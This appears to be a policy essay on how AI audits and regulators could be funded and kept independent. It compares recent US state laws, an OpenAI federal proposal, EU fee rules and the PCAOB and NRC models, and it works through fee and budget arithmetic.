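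Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, provided that its pay doesn't depend on the result. It must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and it must report each year any change in its funding that affects its independence. A verifier with a single wealthy client could probably still satisfy these rules. Under the law's express terms, no developer has to hire a verifier.

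A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This gives companies a reason to pay for verification without requiring it. It also gives them a reason to prefer a verifier whose report is likely to help their defence.

SB 813 doesn't specify who pays for the state's own work. Legilist's *SB 813* summarises an earlier version that would have let a new commission charge applicants and verifiers fees to offset its costs. The final law dropped the commission and the fees and made no appropriation, so the agency will presumably need money from the ordinary state budget. A legislature could then weaken the scheme by giving the agency too little money to hire the staff it needs.

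From 1 January 2029, the other law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the same agency and pay a yearly fee. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and they go into a separate fund that the agency can spend only after the legislature appropriates the money.

The agency estimated that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year for a July 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and shared the cost equally, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. With 500 auditors, each would owe $10,000 to $20,000. The larger number is possible because the final law covers audits of many kinds of AI, but nobody yet knows how many firms will enter the market.

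A commercial auditor can pass the fee on to the developer by raising its prices, but an evaluator that works for free cannot. If an organisation like METR audited a developer's compliance with California law at its own expense, its donors would have to pay the fee for permission to audit as well as the cost of the audit. The agency could avoid this by setting the fee as a percentage of an auditor's income from audits.

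AB 1405 has the more detailed independence rules. A registered auditor must refuse work if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. An auditor also can't examine a system it helped design, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the developer in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead.

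The restriction on auditors joining companies they audit is weaker. An earlier version of the law would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a public office instead of a market for auditors. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law gives rule-making powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. BillTrack50's *NY S08828* (2026), a summary of the amending bill as introduced in January, describes "assessments" that large frontier developers must pay to cover administrative costs. The department already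 funds its supervision of banks and insurers in a similar way.

| Law | Must a developer have an audit? | Who pays the auditor? | Who pays for state oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The audit clause is silent |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it chooses to hire one | Silent |
| California AB 1405 | No | Silent, but reasonable pay is allowed | Auditors, through registration fees from 2029 |
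| New York RAISE Act | No | Not applicable | Large developers, through assessments |

New York's payment rule and Illinois's audit requirement would work better together. A state office funded by every large developer could choose and pay the auditors, so no developer could end an auditor's contract. Currently, developers in New York fund an office that receives their reports, while developers in Illinois buy the audit themselves.

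### Public evaluators with a deadline

The states' laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would adopt much of what California, New York and Illinois have done and then override state laws on the same risks. Large developers would still hire their own auditors each year. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warns that Congress could abolish the state rules before the federal replacement works. The tests and qualified auditors that the replacement relies on mostly don't exist yet.

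Khan also criticises the proposal for not saying who would pay for compliance. Audits and evaluations could become a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to build its first frontier model. OpenAI says its framework should not lock in the industry's present structure, but a few million dollars in compliance costs would matter little to an established company that spends billions on computing. A fee that rose with revenue would help start-ups, as would public funding for a company's first audit.

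OpenAI's proposal would also require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to carry out an evaluation before each release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the budget to finish its evaluations on time.

Suppose CAISI has enough staff for six evaluations a year and developers release ten models. Four would reach the public without a completed evaluation, and nobody would have broken the law. Developers would have a reason to lobby for a small budget, or at least not to lobby for a larger one. If developers paid $2 million per evaluation, fees for the other four models would provide $8 million to hire more staff. Hiring would take time, so CAISI would also need a reserve and the right to extend the deadline.

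Tax funding has the advantage that no developer's payment depends on what the evaluators find. But the amount varies more with politics than with risk, as the thirteenfold gap between the 2024 budgets of Britain's institute and CAISI's predecessor suggests. A government that hopes its country's developers will win a technological race may also prefer to keep its evaluation body small.

Khan suggests that public evaluation might be faster and more independent than building a private market from nothing, since there are only about five frontier developers. This is a good argument, because a private auditor with so few possible clients could not easily afford to lose one. A public body needs only one team per developer, though it must pay enough to keep those teams from joining the companies they examine.

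### Europe charges online platforms

The EU has given its evaluators more power but has not made AI developers pay for them. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's AI Office does this work, so the EU budget funds it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, does not charge model developers a yearly supervisory fee.

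A scientific panel of 60 independent experts has supported the AI Office since 1 June 2026. According to TNW, the panel can formally warn the Commission about a model that poses a concrete risk to the EU as a whole, and the warning lets the Commission open an investigation. If a third of the experts agree, they can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer. The arrangement does not settle who would pay for the computing that a large investigation needs. A panel that had to ask the developer for free credits would face the same difficulty METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

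The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the largest penalty in Illinois. Fines go to the general EU budget, so the AI Office doesn't depend on finding violations to pay its staff.

The EU has a different rule for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which face the strictest duties under its Digital Services Act. Article 43 makes their owners pay a yearly fee for the Commission's supervision. Together, the fees cover the estimated cost of that supervision. Each company's share depends largely on its number of users but cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, roughly its profit after costs and taxes.

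A company with €20 billion of profit therefore pays at most €10 million, and a company that makes a loss pays nothing. That protects struggling firms, but other firms must cover the difference. Meta complained that some companies with many users paid nothing while it paid more than its share. The rule would work especially badly for AI, because a developer can lose billions of euros while training the models that most need examination. A cap based on revenue or computing use would avoid this.

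Meta and TikTok challenged the fee in court. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on what they owed for 2023, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions. The law required it to do so in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member governments can reject. The court did not rule against the fee itself, and it kept the old decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, so the Commission did not have to repay the money at once. The Commission described the fault as procedural and said it would adopt the necessary act.

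The case shows that a legally sound fee can fail because of its formula. Companies already disagree about how to count users, and the operations in a training run are harder to count, so an AI regulator that charged by computing power would face harder disputes. Legislators should write the formula into the law itself, or at least specify who may set it and how. They should also let the regulator keep collecting provisional payments during a lawsuit, since the companies that would gain most from a break in payments can afford the best lawyers.

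### Fees from listed companies and nuclear plants

American financial regulation separates payment for audits from payment for oversight of the auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million. All but the smallest listed companies pay a compulsory fee that rises with their market value, and these fees cover most of the budget. Stockbrokers pay a smaller part.

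Each company still hires its own auditor and pays it separately from the fee, so an auditor can still lose a client by being strict. But the auditor must also satisfy inspectors whom the client doesn't pay directly and can't dismiss. By law, a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor, which makes the auditor somewhat less dependent on the managers whose accounts it checks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) develops Brundage's idea of a similar body for AI, an "auditor of auditors". This body would be a nonprofit, and the government would give final approval to its standards. The paper also calls for standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. An auditor of auditors is useful only if it can repeat enough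 of an auditor's work to find mistakes. California's registry can investigate complaints, but at $5 million to $10 million a year it could not inspect audits on anything like the PCAOB's scale.

A PCAOB for AI would also be expensive relative to the number of audits. The PCAOB spreads its cost over thousands of listed companies. If five developers had to support even a $20 million board, each would owe an average of $4 million on top of the cost of its own audit. With so few audits to check, it would probably be cheaper for the public body to do them itself.

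The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works in roughly that way. Its own staff license and inspect American nuclear plants, and Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. In 2025, the companies paid a little over $300 an hour for work on their own applications and inspections. They also pay a yearly fee, roughly $5 million for each operating power reactor, for work that benefits the whole industry.

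This division would suit AI well. A yearly charge could pay for permanent staff and laboratories, while a developer that submitted an unusually complicated model would pay for the extra hours. If five specialists spent 1,000 hours each on a model at $300 an hour, the bill would be $1.5 million. The regulator would choose the specialists, and the developer would owe the fee whatever they found.

When a regulator charges by the hour, the developer may suspect it of working slowly to earn more, and the regulator may have less reason to simplify its procedures. Hourly charges are hardest on small applicants, because a new design can need more examination than a familiar one. Congress responded to this complaint in 2024 by ordering a reduced hourly rate, less than half the normal one, for companies that apply to build advanced reactors. An AI law could offer the same discount for a start-up's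 first frontier model.

Yearly fees are also less stable when there are few payers. The United States has more than 90 power reactors, so if one closed and the NRC's costs stayed the same, the others would pay only about 1 per cent more. If one of five AI developers paying equal fees left the market, the others would pay 25 per cent more. A reserve worth a year's fees would give the regulator time to reduce its costs or find other funding.

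### Do regulators favour the industries that fund them?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises instead of the public. The best-known failures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had less to do with fee funding than with concern for the finances of the companies they supervised and with jobs at those companies.

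In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted certain nuclear plants to check their reactor lids for cracks by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio asked for more time, and the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel, leaving only a thin metal lining to contain the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to reduce the owner's financial losses.

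The owner would have owed its yearly fee whether or not the plant closed for an inspection, so the fee probably didn't cause the regulator's mistake. A tax-funded regulator might have made the same mistake, since its staff would also have known how much an early shutdown would cost. An AI regulator would feel similar pressure if it had to delay a model on which a developer had spent billions. A clear rule for when to stop a release, written before anyone knows which company it will affect, would probably protect the regulator from that pressure better than changing how it is funded.

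Thousands of listed companies funded the PCAOB through a fee, so the accounting firm KPMG had no control over the PCAOB's budget, but it could offer the inspectors better jobs. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It then reviewed and altered its paperwork for some of them. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams.

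This makes California's decision to drop the 12-month ban look unwise. Frontier developers pay very high salaries, and an auditor who hopes to work for one may be more lenient with it than an auditor who only wants another contract. But some experts will refuse to become auditors if a ban closes off the best jobs in their field. The regulator could pay former auditors during the waiting period, which would cost $4 million a year for ten people at $400,000 each.

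A regulator funded by a statutory fee is still vulnerable to legislators. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises American financial markets. The Senate removed the provision. Companies that object to a fee-funded regulator can lobby to abolish it, much as they can lobby to cut the budget of a tax-funded one. The advantage of a fee is that a hostile legislature usually has to pass a new law to stop the regulator's work, whereas it can deprive a tax-funded body of money by doing nothing.

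### Would audit fees raise $10 million?

The only widely cited estimate of what AI audit fees could raise is Curl's $10 million a year. It is based on about 45 companies each paying roughly $200,000, which totals $9 million before rounding. Both the number of companies and the price are doubtful.

Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. Curl's figure of 45 covers companies that build general-purpose models, which may be nowhere near the frontier. Under a treaty limited to the most dangerous models, the number of companies paying would be closer to five than 45. At Curl's price, five companies would pay only $1 million in total.

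The price, on the other hand, is probably too low. At the cost per employee in AVERI's fundraising plan, $200,000 would pay one person for about five months. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents used twice that amount in computing credits alone. The audit that Illinois requires might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, because it consists largely of comparing a company's conduct with its own framework. Testing whether a frontier model's safeguards can withstand a determined attacker would cost much more.

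For comparison, Curl cites the $2.2 million that publicly traded companies spend on average to comply with American financial reporting rules. That figure includes the companies' internal work, so it isn't the price of an audit, but it shows how much large companies already accept spending on compliance.

| Charge per company | Five companies | 45 companies |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1 million | $9 million |
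| $2.2 million | $11 million | $99 million |

Curl's total is therefore plausible, but for different reasons from his. Five companies paying the higher amount would raise about as much as he expected from 45 paying the lower one, and the five could afford it more easily. $2.2 million is 0.44 per cent of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, compared with 44 per cent for one of the smaller companies on Curl's list with, say, $5 million in revenue.

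The larger problem is that these sums are income before costs. If an international agency charges $200,000 for an audit that costs it $200,000, it has nothing left for inspecting data centres. If each audit cost $150,000 instead, 45 companies would provide a surplus of $2.25 million, little more than 2 per cent of a $100 million budget. Five companies paying $2.2 million each for audits that cost $1 million would leave $6 million. To finance the rest of its work from developers, the agency would have to charge far more than the audits cost. That charge would be a levy, and the law should define it as one and set the rate by a formula.
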